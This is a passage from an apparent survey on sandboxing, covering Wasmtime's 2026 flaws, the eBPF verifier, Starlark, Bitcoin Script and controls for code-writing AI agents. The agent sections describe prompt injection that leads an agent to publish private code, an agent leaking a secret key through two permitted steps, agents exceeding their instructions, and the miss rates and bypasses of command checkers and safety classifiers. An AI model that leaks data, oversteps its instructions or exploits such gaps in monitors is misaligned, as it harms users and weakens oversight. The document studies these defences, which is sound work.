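Wasmtime runs WebAssembly outside browsers. Its developers were more careful than most. They wrote it in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, audited the libraries it used, and tested it continuously with random inputs. Researchers also formally verified part of its main compiler, Cranelift.

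On April 9, 2026, the developers nevertheless published twelve security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. The batch doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the developers had found eleven of the twelve vulnerabilities themselves in three weeks, using large language models. A user ran into the twelfth, a minor one, in ordinary use and reported it.

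The team came from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego. They built a system of several AI agents that examined the most sensitive code, mainly the compilers and the parts written without Rust's protections. The system then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw, which filtered out false alarms.

| Where the flaws were | Flaws found with AI | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, a newer and simpler compiler | 4 | 1 |
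| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | 1 |
| Conversion of text between components | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere in the runtime | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the flaws were in the compilers, which Native Client had kept out of its trusted base. The two critical flaws could let a guest read or write outside its own memory. Neither affected Cranelift on x86-64 processors, historically the most common combination in production and the one people had examined most closely.

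The developers missed the three text flaws because their random tests had checked that components exchanged valid text correctly, but not what happened with invalid text, which a hostile guest would naturally try first. The ARM64 versions of both compilers had no continuous random testing because the Google service that Wasmtime used for it did not offer ARM64 machines.

Formal verification missed Cranelift's critical flaw because the proof covered an older version of the compiler's rules for turning operations into machine instructions. Researchers had used a mathematical model of these rules to prove them correct in peer-reviewed work. Wasmtime 32.0.0 changed the rules and introduced the error, but nobody updated the model. When the developers did update it, the proof failed at the same flaw that the AI search had found. They now plan to rerun the verification automatically whenever the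 rules change.

The proof about Caja omitted parts of the system from the start, whereas Cranelift's covered the right code at first but no longer matched it after the code changed.

At least in Cranelift, the flaw was less dangerous in practice than its score of 9.0 out of 10 suggests. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that it affected only ARM64 machines and modules with a newer, 64-bit type of memory. Hosts that kept the default Spectre protections on were also safe.

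### More flaws by December

The AI search missed many flaws that were found later in the year. It had seemed complete in April because it made most of its discoveries in the first week and none after the second.

On May 20, Crichton (2026) told Wasmtime users in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* that another security release would come the next day, with a highest severity of "high". In October, Wasmtime's developers published two more critical flaws in Cranelift, each with a score of 9.9. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that one affected only ARM64, but the other affected every type of processor, including the x86-64 machines that April's critical flaws had not affected. Both were already present in some of the versions released in April as fixes. Another flaw followed on December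 4, with a score of 9.8, and OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) lists it as affecting even older versions.

All three flaws occur when a program is so large or unusual that a number inside the compiler no longer fits in the space reserved for it. Programs almost never reach such sizes in ordinary use, so the errors would have gone unnoticed, but someone writing a guest program can trigger them deliberately. The Hacker News found no reports of attacks using the October flaws, and noted that the danger was greatest for services that compile strangers' modules. One such service is Fastly, which runs its customers' code on Wasmtime.

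By late November, stack.watch had counted 65 flaws for the year in Bytecode Alliance software, mostly Wasmtime, up from between five and eight in each of the previous five years. Its totals differ somewhat from the project's own. Much of the increase probably came from closer scrutiny rather than worse software. Wasmtime's developers say that AI tools revealed long-standing flaws, and vm2 had already shown that a lack of reported flaws can mean that few people have looked for them.

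The software's growth also contributed, since many of the flaws listed for October and November affect only version 46 or later, often in code for a new version of WASI. Most of these let a guest crash the host or use up its memory. Others let guests bypass a host's restrictions on web requests, for instance by sending data to an address when the host had allowed them only to receive data from it.

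The developers now require an AI search for flaws before giving a new feature their highest level of support. Attackers can run similar searches, so hosts have less time to install fixes. Hosts that still run Wasmtime's version 24 series cannot get fixes at all, because its support ended in August 2026, two months before the first of the three later compiler flaws became public.

### Why WebAssembly outlasted applets

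By October 2017 all the major browsers supported WebAssembly, according to Slashdot's *All Major Browsers Now Support WebAssembly*. It has since spread to servers like Fastly's, to products like Figma and to tools that run code for AI agents. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported flaws in sandboxes that such tools base on Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly. The flaws affected seven products.

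Like WebAssembly, Java applets at first had the support of the leading browsers and ran portable code that the browser checked in advance. But applets came to depend on a separate plug-in from one company, just as Native Client depended on Chrome. WebAssembly runs inside the JavaScript engine that every browser needs anyway, so users install nothing. Developers can use it for one slow part of a page and write the rest in JavaScript, whereas web authors who chose applets or Tcl had to take a risk on a whole new platform.

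WebAssembly also suited existing code better than most language sandboxes did. Programs had to be written specifically for Joe-E and ADsafe, and Caja struggled to support existing code. Companies with large C and C++ programs, such as games and video editors, could compile them for WebAssembly and keep most of the code. They accepted that WebAssembly had no file or network access of its own because the page could supply whatever the program needed.

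WebAssembly was easier to maintain because its standard was small. It came with no library, so browser makers only had to get the compiler and a few dozen kinds of instruction right, whereas Java's developers had to maintain permission checks throughout a large library.

WASI brings back some of Java's difficulty, as its recent flaws show. But a host can leave out the parts of WASI it doesn't need, and a guest that never received the web-request functions can't exploit a flaw in them. Every guest's code passes through the compiler, however, so a host can't avoid compiler errors this way. Hosts that run strangers' modules can limit the damage from those errors by putting an operating-system sandbox around the runtime, as Chrome does.

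## Languages that limit computation itself: eBPF, Starlark and Bitcoin Script, 1993 to 2026

WebAssembly lets a guest perform any calculation, so the host has to add any time limit. Some designers have instead built computation limits into the language, mainly for hosts that cannot safely wait for a guest to finish. An endless loop inside an operating system's kernel, for example, can freeze the whole machine.

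### From packet filter to kernel extension

eBPF, the most widely used of these languages, began as a filter for network traffic. Monitoring programs such as tcpdump usually need only a few of the packets that pass through a computer, and copying every packet out of the kernel is slow. In 1993 Steven McCanne and Van Jacobson published the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which let a monitoring program give the kernel a short filter to run on each packet. A filter could only jump forwards, so it never executed more instructions than it contained. Its only effect was to return the number of bytes of the packet to keep.

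In 2014 Linux developers turned this design into eBPF (extended BPF). Guest programs could now call selected kernel functions and store data between runs. Companies use eBPF to customise networking, storage and the scheduling of programs on the processor. The traditional way to do this is with a kernel module, but a simple programming error in a module can crash the kernel, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*. This risk helps explain why developers have accepted eBPF's restrictions.

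### How the verifier checks a guest

Developers usually write eBPF guests in C and compile them to bytecode. When someone loads a guest, the kernel's verifier checks the bytecode, and the kernel then translates it into machine code.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first looks for unreachable instructions and forbidden loops. It then simulates the guest along every possible path. For each register, it records whether the value is a number or a pointer (a memory address) and the range of possible values. For instance, a byte loaded from memory must be between 0 and 255, so after multiplication by 14 it is between 0 and 3,570. If the guest tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on one path and a maximum of 8 on the other.

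The documentation includes a guest that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a packet. In simplified C:

```
start = packet->data;             // address of the first byte
end   = packet->data_end;         // address just past the last byte
if (start + 14 > end) return 0;   // too short: give up
type  = *(u16 *)(start + 12);     // read bytes 12 and 13
```

The verifier keeps track of how many bytes the guest may safely read from `start`:

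| Point in the program | Safe bytes from `start` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After the first two lines | 0 | Continue |
| Third line, packet too short | 0 | The guest exits without reading |
| Third line, packet long enough | 14 | Continue |
| Fourth line | 14 | Accepted, because bytes 12 and 13 are among them |

Without the third line, the number of safe bytes is still 0 when the guest reads the packet, so the verifier rejects the program even if every packet on that network is long enough.

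Simulating every path can take a very long time, since twenty successive `if` statements can produce 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. The verifier therefore stops following a path when it reaches a point in the program that it has already accepted under conditions that include the current ones.

### From 4,096 instructions to a million

At first, an eBPF program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, called the ban on loops "heavy-handed" because it excluded many useful programs. In a conference talk, Fastabend (2018) described how developers got around the ban by having the compiler copy a loop's body once for each repetition, and by rewriting their code repeatedly until the verifier accepted the result.

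The ban on loops let the verifier limit a guest's running time, a major advantage that kernel developers discussed at their meeting bpfconf (2019). Without loops, the verifier always simulated at least as many instructions as the guest could execute in one run, so a cap on simulated instructions also capped executed ones.

In 2019, Linux 5.2 raised the limit for privileged users, such as administrators, to a million instructions. The limit applies to the total number of instructions the verifier simulates, so a short program with many paths can exceed it. Ordinary users kept the old limit of 4,096.

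Linux 5.3 then allowed privileged users to write loops. Starovoitov's patch, *bpf: introduce bounded loops* (2019), makes the verifier simulate every repetition. If the program returns to an earlier state, the verifier reports an infinite loop. The limit of a million instructions stops other infinite loops, but it also rules out some loops that would end. For example, the verifier rejects a two-instruction loop that counts to a million, because it would have to simulate two million instructions to confirm that the loop ends.

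Developers soon wanted longer loops. According to eBPF Chirp's *Loops and Iterators in eBPF*, Linux 5.17 added a kernel function that repeats a piece of guest code up to about 8 million times. These repetitions don't count towards the limit because the loop is in the kernel's code. Guests can also nest these loops. Code inside two nested loops could run about 64 trillion times, which would take about 18 hours at a billion repetitions per second. The guest is still guaranteed to terminate, but not necessarily within a practical amount of time.

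eBPF programs have gained most of their new powers through the functions they can call. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* explains that eBPF's design forces developers to add major features this way. Developers now mostly add kfuncs, which are kernel functions that eBPF programs can call but that are not guaranteed to stay the same. Kernel modules can also add kfuncs. eBPF limits the effects of each program type with an allowlist of functions, and these lists grow as users ask for more.

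### Closed to ordinary users

Linux began letting ordinary users load some types of eBPF program in 2016. In a discussion about widening this access, *bpf: unprivileged BPF access via /dev/bpf*, Starovoitov (2019) asked the developer Andy Lutomirski whether the kernel community should really work towards containers that could run "arbitrary code downloaded from the internet", and Lutomirski said yes.

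In May 2021, *bpf: Add kconfig knob for disabling unpriv bpf by default* (Borkmann, 2021) added a Linux build option that denied ordinary users access to eBPF unless an administrator restored it. That October, Gupta (2021), an Intel developer, proposed turning the option on by default in *bpf: Disallow unprivileged bpf by default*, and Linux did so from version 5.16. Gupta argued that ordinary users could exploit speculative-execution leaks on processors without protection, and that many Linux distributions had already disabled this access.

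Cascardo gave the Ubuntu developers' broader reason in *Disable unprivileged BPF by default*, writing that people had found "a lot of security issues" over the years even though the kernel restricted and verified BPF programs.

eBPF's purpose has changed as a result. Jia and colleagues report that its developers no longer pursue use by ordinary users, and that its safety model now covers programming errors and not malicious attacks. The verifier still runs on every guest, but mostly to protect administrators from mistakes in software they have chosen to install.

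### Where the flaws were

*Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counts 56 publicly registered eBPF flaws from 2010 to 2023, most of them in the verifier. One flaw from 2022 arose because the verifier relied on a blocklist that had not been updated as the language grew, a problem the Python sandboxes also had. Some kernel functions return a pointer that may be empty, and guests must not do arithmetic on it before checking that it isn't. The verifier had a list of pointer types to which this rule applied and allowed arithmetic on any type not listed. Linux 5.8 introduced another pointer type that could be empty, but nobody added it to the list, so the verifier allowed arithmetic on it.

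That example comes from *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which compiled a much larger collection of 2,766 flaws from 2016 to 2025. About two-thirds were in the runtime, which includes the functions that guests call and the kernel objects they use. Less than a fifth were in the verifier. The two counts differ largely because 88% of the larger collection comes from fixes to the kernel's source code, most of which never appeared in a public list of vulnerabilities. Many of the flaws they fixed may have been ordinary bugs that no attacker could use.

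Still, the larger count shows how much of the trusted base the verifier leaves unchecked. Chen and colleagues examined 642 of the flaws in detail. The largest group, 135 flaws, involved timing or locking errors between concurrent activities. In another 100, eBPF gave guests a route to existing flaws elsewhere in the kernel. The verifier checks that a guest passes valid arguments to a kernel function, but it does not check the function itself.

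No one has proved the whole eBPF verifier correct. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls this a huge undertaking, because the verifier has many features and its code changes with every kernel release. Researchers have verified parts of it. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* describes Agni, a tool that uses the verifier's C code to automatically check how it calculates number ranges. Agni's developers ran it on 16 kernel versions.

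### Safe programs it refuses

A sound checker for a general-purpose language has to reject some safe programs, and eBPF's verifier rejects a good many. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a guest writes two records into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and may use only the remaining 800 − u bytes. It therefore ends at the latest at

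u + (800 − u) = 800

and always fits. But the verifier stores a separate range for each register and does not record that the two numbers are related. It has a starting position between 0 and 800 and a length between 0 and 800, and adds them:

[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

Since 1,600 is greater than 800, the verifier rejects the guest.

Jia and colleagues collected 72 changes that developers of three popular eBPF projects made to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to simplify a program or split it into smaller ones. One tool that speeds up a database cache should have needed two eBPF programs, but its developers had to divide it into seven. In 22 cases, the source code was already correct C, and developers rewrote it only to make the compiler produce bytecode that the verifier would accept.

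The verifier's error messages often don't help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that a message marks where checking stopped, which may be far from the line that caused the problem. A tool that locates the cause raised the number of programs an AI model could repair in one attempt from 22 to 38 out of 75.

*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, November 2025) proposed a way to accept more of these programs. When the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe, a program outside the kernel searches for a mathematical proof, which the kernel then checks. With such proofs, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. The kernel's safety does not depend on the search code, which has more than 500,000 lines. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines.

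However, those 5,000 lines become part of the trusted base. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in them, including cases where the checker accepted proof steps without examining them. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe guest past the verifier. Their replacement checker, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. In their tests, it accepted every valid proof that the original accepted and ran 1.3 times as fast. It still relies on the rest of the verifier to specify correctly what needs proving.

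### Starlark, for builds that finish and repeat

Bazel, Google's build tool, uses the Starlark language to describe what to build and how. Starlark looks like Python, but Bazel's *Starlark Language* notes that it leaves out most Python features and is not a general-purpose language. OSInet's *Starlark* lists the main omissions, including `while` loops, recursion (functions that call themselves), and all access to files and the network. A `for` loop can only go through a sequence that already exists, so every Starlark program finishes.

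The language also has no clock and no random numbers, so the same build description gives the same result on every machine. These restrictions are convenient for users, because a company with thousands of build files wants them to behave predictably, and few build descriptions need an open-ended loop.

The program that runs Starlark can add functions of its own, as Donovan, in *Starlark in Go*, explains. For the contract task, a host could add two:

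```
def summarise(names):
    for name in names:
        append_summary(read_contract(name)[:200])
```

This guest can work within Starlark's restrictions because the list of contracts is finite. Other users wanted fewer restrictions, and the Go and Rust versions of Starlark can both allow recursion.

A Starlark program can still be very expensive to run:

```
def grow():
    s = "x"
    for i in range(40):
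        s = s + s
    return s
```

Each repetition doubles the text, so forty repetitions produce 2⁴⁰ characters, more than a trillion. To limit resource use, a host has to count steps and memory as well.

### Bitcoin's disabled operations

The same doubling is behind a dispute about Bitcoin Script. Each Bitcoin payment contains a short program, and to spend the money, someone must supply data, usually a digital signature, that makes the program succeed. Script has no loops because thousands of computers must run every program to check the ledger.

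In 2010 Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled 16 operations, including OP_CAT, which joins two pieces of data. According to Spark's *OP_CAT*, the worry was that a script could repeatedly double a piece of data by copying it and joining the two copies. After forty rounds the data would exceed a terabyte, and a script could do this without a loop by listing the two operations forty times. Bitcoin now limits each piece of data to 520 bytes, so this attack would no longer work, but OP_CAT is still disabled.

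The debate about restoring OP_CAT has shifted to how people would use it. Spark's *OP_CAT and the Great Covenant Debate* explains that the operation would allow covenants, spending conditions that continue to apply from one transaction to the next. Supporters want them for vaults that protect savings, while others worry about security and the incentives of the miners who process transactions. A Script program can only allow or refuse a payment, so limiting what it can compute also limits the conditions that owners can attach to their money.

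In March 2026, Russell proposed limiting the computation a script can use with a budget (*BIP440*, 2026) and, in a second proposal, restoring the disabled operations. *Submission of varops budget and tapscript leaf 0xc2 BIPS* (2026) reports that, after tests on more types of computer, Russell had made some operations use more of the budget so that the slowest scripts would take no longer to check than they do today. Bitcoin Index, in *Rusty Russell Proposes Two BIPs to Restore Disabled Bitcoin Script Opcodes* (2026), doubted that Bitcoin's cautious developers would accept restoring fifteen operations at once, when they had debated OP_CAT alone for years without a decision.

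### When computation limits pay

A host that can safely stop a guest partway through can allow loops in the guest's language. Rex, an alternative to eBPF by Jia and colleagues, does this inside the kernel. Its guests are written in a safe subset of Rust, and a timer stops any that run too long. Rex then releases any resources the guest held, such as a lock that other parts of the kernel need. The tradeoff is that the Rust compiler becomes part of the trusted base.

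Bitcoin limits scripts by counting operations, which gives the same result on every computer. With a timer, a script might finish on a fast computer but time out on a slow one, and the two would then record different owners for the same money. Software builds also need identical results on different machines.

Limiting computation also makes programs easier to analyse. If a guest program has no loops or recursion, a checker can list every sequence of calls it might make. CaMeL, a restricted interpreter for AI agents released in 2025, similarly bans user-defined functions. But the analysis prevents harm only if the host has a policy on which calls to allow, because a program without loops can still read a contract and send it to a competitor.

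In eBPF, a single permitted call can do a lot of damage. One function lets guests that monitor running programs read any part of the kernel's memory, and another lets them overwrite the memory of the program running at that moment. The Linux kernel documentation describes the second function as suitable only for experiments and prototypes, and the kernel prints a warning whenever someone loads a guest that uses it. Networking guests go through the same verifier but cannot read arbitrary kernel memory, because the function that does this is not on the list of functions they may call.

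## AI agents begin to act by writing code, 2023 to 2026

Early AI agents acted in a language with even stricter computation limits than eBPF or Starlark. At each step an agent could make one tool call, which its model usually wrote in JSON, a text format for structured data:

```
{"tool": "read_contract", "arguments": {"name": "acme.txt"}}
```

This language has no variables, loops or conditions, so the model has to do that work itself. To find every contract that mentions a penalty in a folder of 200, it must request and read all 200. With a code action it can write one short program instead:

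```
for name in list_contracts():
    text = read_contract(name)
    if "penalty" in text:
        append_summary(name + ": " + text[:200])
```

### What code actions improved

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, compared Python programs (an approach they named CodeAct) with JSON calls and with calls in a fixed text format. They tested 17 models. When a task needed only one call, most models did about as well or better with Python. The larger differences came from 82 harder tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually required several tools. An agent had ten turns to find the exact answer. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, had these results:

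| Format of the agent's actions | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Python program | 74.4% | 5.5 |
| Fixed text format | 53.7% | 7.7 |
| JSON | 52.4% | 7.6 |

Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The open models solved at most 16% of these tasks in any format, so their results are weak evidence about which format is better. But the advantage of code grew as models became more capable, so it mattered more for later models.

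By 2025 agents also had far more tools. In November 2024 Anthropic had released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and some developers were connecting thousands of tools to one agent. The model had to read a description of every tool before it started, and then every result the tools returned. Companies pay for this reading by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word.

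In September 2025, Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* described Cloudflare's approach, which turns the tools into ordinary functions and gives the model a single tool for running programs that call them. Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than tool calls because their training data contains code from millions of real projects but only a small number of contrived tool calls. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. Open models did badly with JSON tool calls, while commercial models, which their developers had probably trained to use JSON, did reasonably well.

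Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* followed in November. Its example is an agent that copies a meeting transcript from one service to another. With separate tool calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can pass the transcript directly between the services. In Anthropic's example, doing this and loading only the necessary tool descriptions reduces the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Cloudflare reported a saving of 81%, which WorkOS traces to one complex task. By March 2026, code actions were the default in Cloudflare's product for managing MCP connections, according to its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

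These companies adopted code actions mainly to save money and get better results. Anthropic acknowledged a security disadvantage, since code written by a model needs a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls do not.

### The bibliography agent

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates the resulting dilemma with an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer writes one function to search DBLP, one to fetch a paper's entry, and one to append an entry to the bibliography file.

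If the agent can call these functions from a general interpreter, it can fetch twenty entries, sort them by year and append the earliest. But it can also invent an entry and write it to the file with the language's ordinary file functions. The developer could instead offer only fixed tools and replace the append function with one that fetches an entry and writes it in a single step. The agent then couldn't add an invented entry, but it also couldn't sort, so the model would have to read the entries one by one to find the earliest.

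Zhou and colleagues solve this with ELBA, a system that checks the types in an agent's program and completed about twice as many tasks as the restricted interpreter CaMeL when both enforced policies. For this particular rule, though, a simpler design would also work. The host can put the combined tool inside an interpreter that has no file functions:

```
papers = dblp_search("differential privacy")
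first = min(papers, key=lambda p: dblp_fetch(p).year)
fetch_and_append(first)
```

The agent can sort the papers in any way, and every entry still comes from DBLP because the program passes the last function only a paper's identifier. This works when a program can refer to the data without supplying it, but not for another rule Zhou and colleagues mention, that one customer's data must never reach another customer. An agent that writes to customer B has to supply the text of the message, which may contain something the agent read about customer A.

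### Where agents run their code

Most developers run agents' code in containers, according to Varda, Pai and Gupta in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*. Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each product. InfoQ (2026) reports that code from Anthropic's chat service runs in a temporary container under gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. That code cannot access the user's own files. The developer Simon Willison writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a full virtual machine.

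Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has to work on the developer's own files. In October 2025, Anthropic announced sandboxing for it, built on features of macOS and Linux. The agent can write inside its working folder but needs permission to write elsewhere, and a separate program outside the sandbox lets it contact only approved internet domains. Anthropic notes that these limits also apply to every program the agent starts, whatever language it is written in. InfoQ reports that, according to Anthropic, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

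Such a sandbox can forbid whole folders and domains, but Zhou and colleagues point out that its rules cannot refer to logical resources, such as all the files on one branch of a code repository. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users must configure each new ability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation.

Cloudflare runs code actions in isolates, which are separate instances of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Varda and colleagues say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a container takes hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. Cloudflare can therefore create an isolate for each code action and discard it afterwards. It disables the general network functions and gives the guest code an object, which serves as a capability, for each service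 the agent may use. These objects also keep passwords out of the sandbox, because the host adds the password after a request leaves the sandbox.

Varda and colleagues prefer this to filtering web requests, because a filter must handle every possible meaning of a request, while a narrow object offers only the functions its author chose. The drawbacks are that agents mostly have to write JavaScript and that V8 has more security bugs than the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare therefore adds a second sandbox and installs V8's security fixes within hours.

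WebAssembly gives the host similar control over imports. If the host requires the agent to name the folders each module may open, the log of those requests shows which files the agent could have changed. A log of shell commands cannot show this, because one command may start a program that can change any file the user can.

Pydantic's *Monty* is a new interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. It contains none of the C code that made Stinner give up on pysandbox. A guest starts without files or network access and can use only what the host supplies. Monty also limits time and memory, so a guest that tries to create a trillion-character string gets an error before Monty allocates any memory for it. Monty can save a guest's entire state while the guest waits for a host function, so an agent can wait hours for a person's approval while using few resources.

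Pydantic's timings favour Monty more than they should. They show Monty taking 1.2 milliseconds to provide a new sandbox and run ten short commands, compared with about 200 for WebAssembly and 900 for a local container. But Monty takes its sandbox from a pool of ready ones and keeps its state between commands. The others start from nothing and rerun all earlier commands each time, so they execute 55 commands instead of 10. Monty also can't run Python libraries that depend on C code, such as the data-analysis library Pandas, which Wang and colleagues' agent used. Version 0.0.21 is still labelled "not ready for prime time" on Docs.rs' *monty* page.

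A sandbox around the agent's program does not confine the tools that the program calls. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also reports each file's size to a metrics system. They propose analysing a tool's code to list its effects, and putting small sandboxes inside the tool with a policy that can change from call to call. They have tried a prototype on one outside tool server.

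### A leak made of two permitted steps

Agents can also leak data without breaking any of these limits. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file that contains a secret key from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The user has authorised both steps, but together they publish the key. The researchers saw this happen with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku, with no attacker involved.

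No host that judges each action separately can reliably prevent this. Let p(a) be true if the host allows action a. The host then allows a sequence of actions whenever

p(a₁) ∧ p(a₂) ∧ … ∧ p(aₙ)

If a user sometimes needs to read private files and sometimes needs to publish, p(read) and p(publish) must both be true. The host will therefore allow an agent to read a private file and then publish it. The host could check what the agent publishes for private text, but a program can easily disguise the text. Safe-Tcl's designers had the same problem with policies that were safe separately but unsafe together.

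An attacker can cause such a sequence with prompt injection. Fonseca's *AeonBox* describes an agent with access to a user's public and private code. The agent reads a public page containing an instruction to copy the private code into a public repository, and it has permission for every step. Fonseca argues that existing permissions apply either to one request, which is too narrow to show the problem, or to the whole agent, which is too broad.

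The host therefore has to remember what the agent has read. In AeonBox, Fonseca's experimental system, the agent's programs must pass along a record of the session, which becomes tainted by private data. After the agent reads a repository r,

tainted after = private(r) ∨ tainted before

The function for posting in public accepts only an untainted session, so the compiler rejects a program that reads private code and then posts publicly. This is as crude as ADEPT's labels, because once the agent has read one private repository, it can't post even a harmless question in public during that session. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly turn off blanket restrictions that interfere with their work.

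### Asking the user

All of these systems need a policy, and the simplest is to have the user decide on each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier count by the company. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding task, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code.

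By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had avoided some prompts by writing a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing every command. Java developers had got around their permission files in a similar way, by granting `AllPermission`.

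Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of the ones Claude Code presents. They reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but they evidently read them. A host might get more attention from users by asking them to approve a whole code action, which shows several calls and how they fit together, than by asking about each call.

Anthropic instead uses a second AI model by default to judge the agent's commands. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, where a prompt injection would be. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% still got through. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of those misses, it detected the danger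 but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded when the classifier was in use. The test is weak evidence of the classifier's own effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without it. Fonseca objects that the classifier and the agent learned from the same data and may make the same mistakes.

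### Rules about shell commands

Written rules are more predictable. Many agents check each shell command against a list of allowed or forbidden patterns, but Zhou and colleagues consider this a poor way to express what users want. A user may want to let the agent change anything in one folder, but the rules apply to commands, and one long command may switch folders, edit a file, start a program and save its output.

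Checking commands by matching their text also fails easily, because the checker has to handle everything that shell syntax allows. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code caused it to check only the first of several joined commands against the list of forbidden ones. If a rule allows an interpreter such as Python, the agent can use it to do what other rules forbid, and the checker won't detect it. Claude Code now ignores such broad rules while the classifier is on, although Anthropic admits that its list of them will always be incomplete.

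### Policy languages

A policy language can state rules about actions and resources directly. Amazon's Cedar, a general language for access rules, refuses whatever no rule permits. For the contract task, a rule might be:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"summariser",
    action == Action::"read",
    resource in Folder::"contracts"
);
```

Progent, a language designed for agents, can also restrict the arguments of a tool call, for instance by allowing e-mail to only one address. Both still allow an agent to leak data by combining two permitted steps, unless the host also gives them information about what the agent has already read.

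Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language whose rules name an event, a condition and a response. An agent that e-mails contract summaries might have this rule:

```
rule @check_recipient
trigger SendEmail
check !is_colleague
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent sends an e-mail, an AgentSpec rule can run the test `is_colleague` and, if the recipient fails it, ask the user whether to send the message. A rule can also stop the agent or make the model reconsider. A developer has to write `is_colleague` in an ordinary programming language, so the test is part of the trusted base.

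In the developers' experiments, AgentSpec's rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code and all the hazardous actions of simulated household robots, adding milliseconds of delay. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later got quite different results with expert-written AgentSpec rules in *AutoSpec*. The rules for code caught 97.4% of unsafe runs, but nearly half of their alarms were false. The rules for robots raised no false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the dangers.

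### Rules that models write or learn

Few people want to write such rules, so researchers have used models to write them. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules for household robots. Of the alarms these rules raised, 95.56% were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Its rules for code caught 87.26% of risky programs. A prompt injection could manipulate a model that writes policies, so some systems give that model only the user's request and other trusted text.

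AutoSpec, Ma and colleagues' system, instead improves existing rules using examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In their illustration, the first rule flags every network call:

1. The rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that install software packages. AutoSpec searches for a property that separates them from the unsafe scripts and adds an exception for package managers.
2. The rule still misses a script that sends out passwords by a route the network test doesn't recognise. AutoSpec adds a second condition, for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside server.

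Ma and colleagues measured the results by precision P (the share of alarms that are correct), recall R (the share of dangers caught) and a combined score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R):

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, written by experts | 54.4% | 97.4% | 0.698 |
| Code, after AutoSpec | 96.0% | 100% | 0.980 |
| Robots, written by experts | 100% | 32.7% | 0.493 |
| Robots, after AutoSpec | 92.5% | 94.2% | 0.933 |

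People can read and check the finished rules, which they can't do with a classifier. But the code test was easier than real use, because an AI model generated the safe examples and was told to avoid triggering the properties that the rules test for. The code examples also averaged only 1.4 recorded events, so they hardly test whether AutoSpec can detect a leak spread over several steps.

The experiments used hand-labelled examples. In ordinary use, Ma and colleagues want AutoSpec to take its labels from users' decisions to approve or reject an agent's actions. If those users are as tired as Anthropic's testers, they will approve many dangerous commands, and AutoSpec will learn to classify those commands as safe.

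## Restricted interpreters for agents: CaMeL and Quasar, 2025

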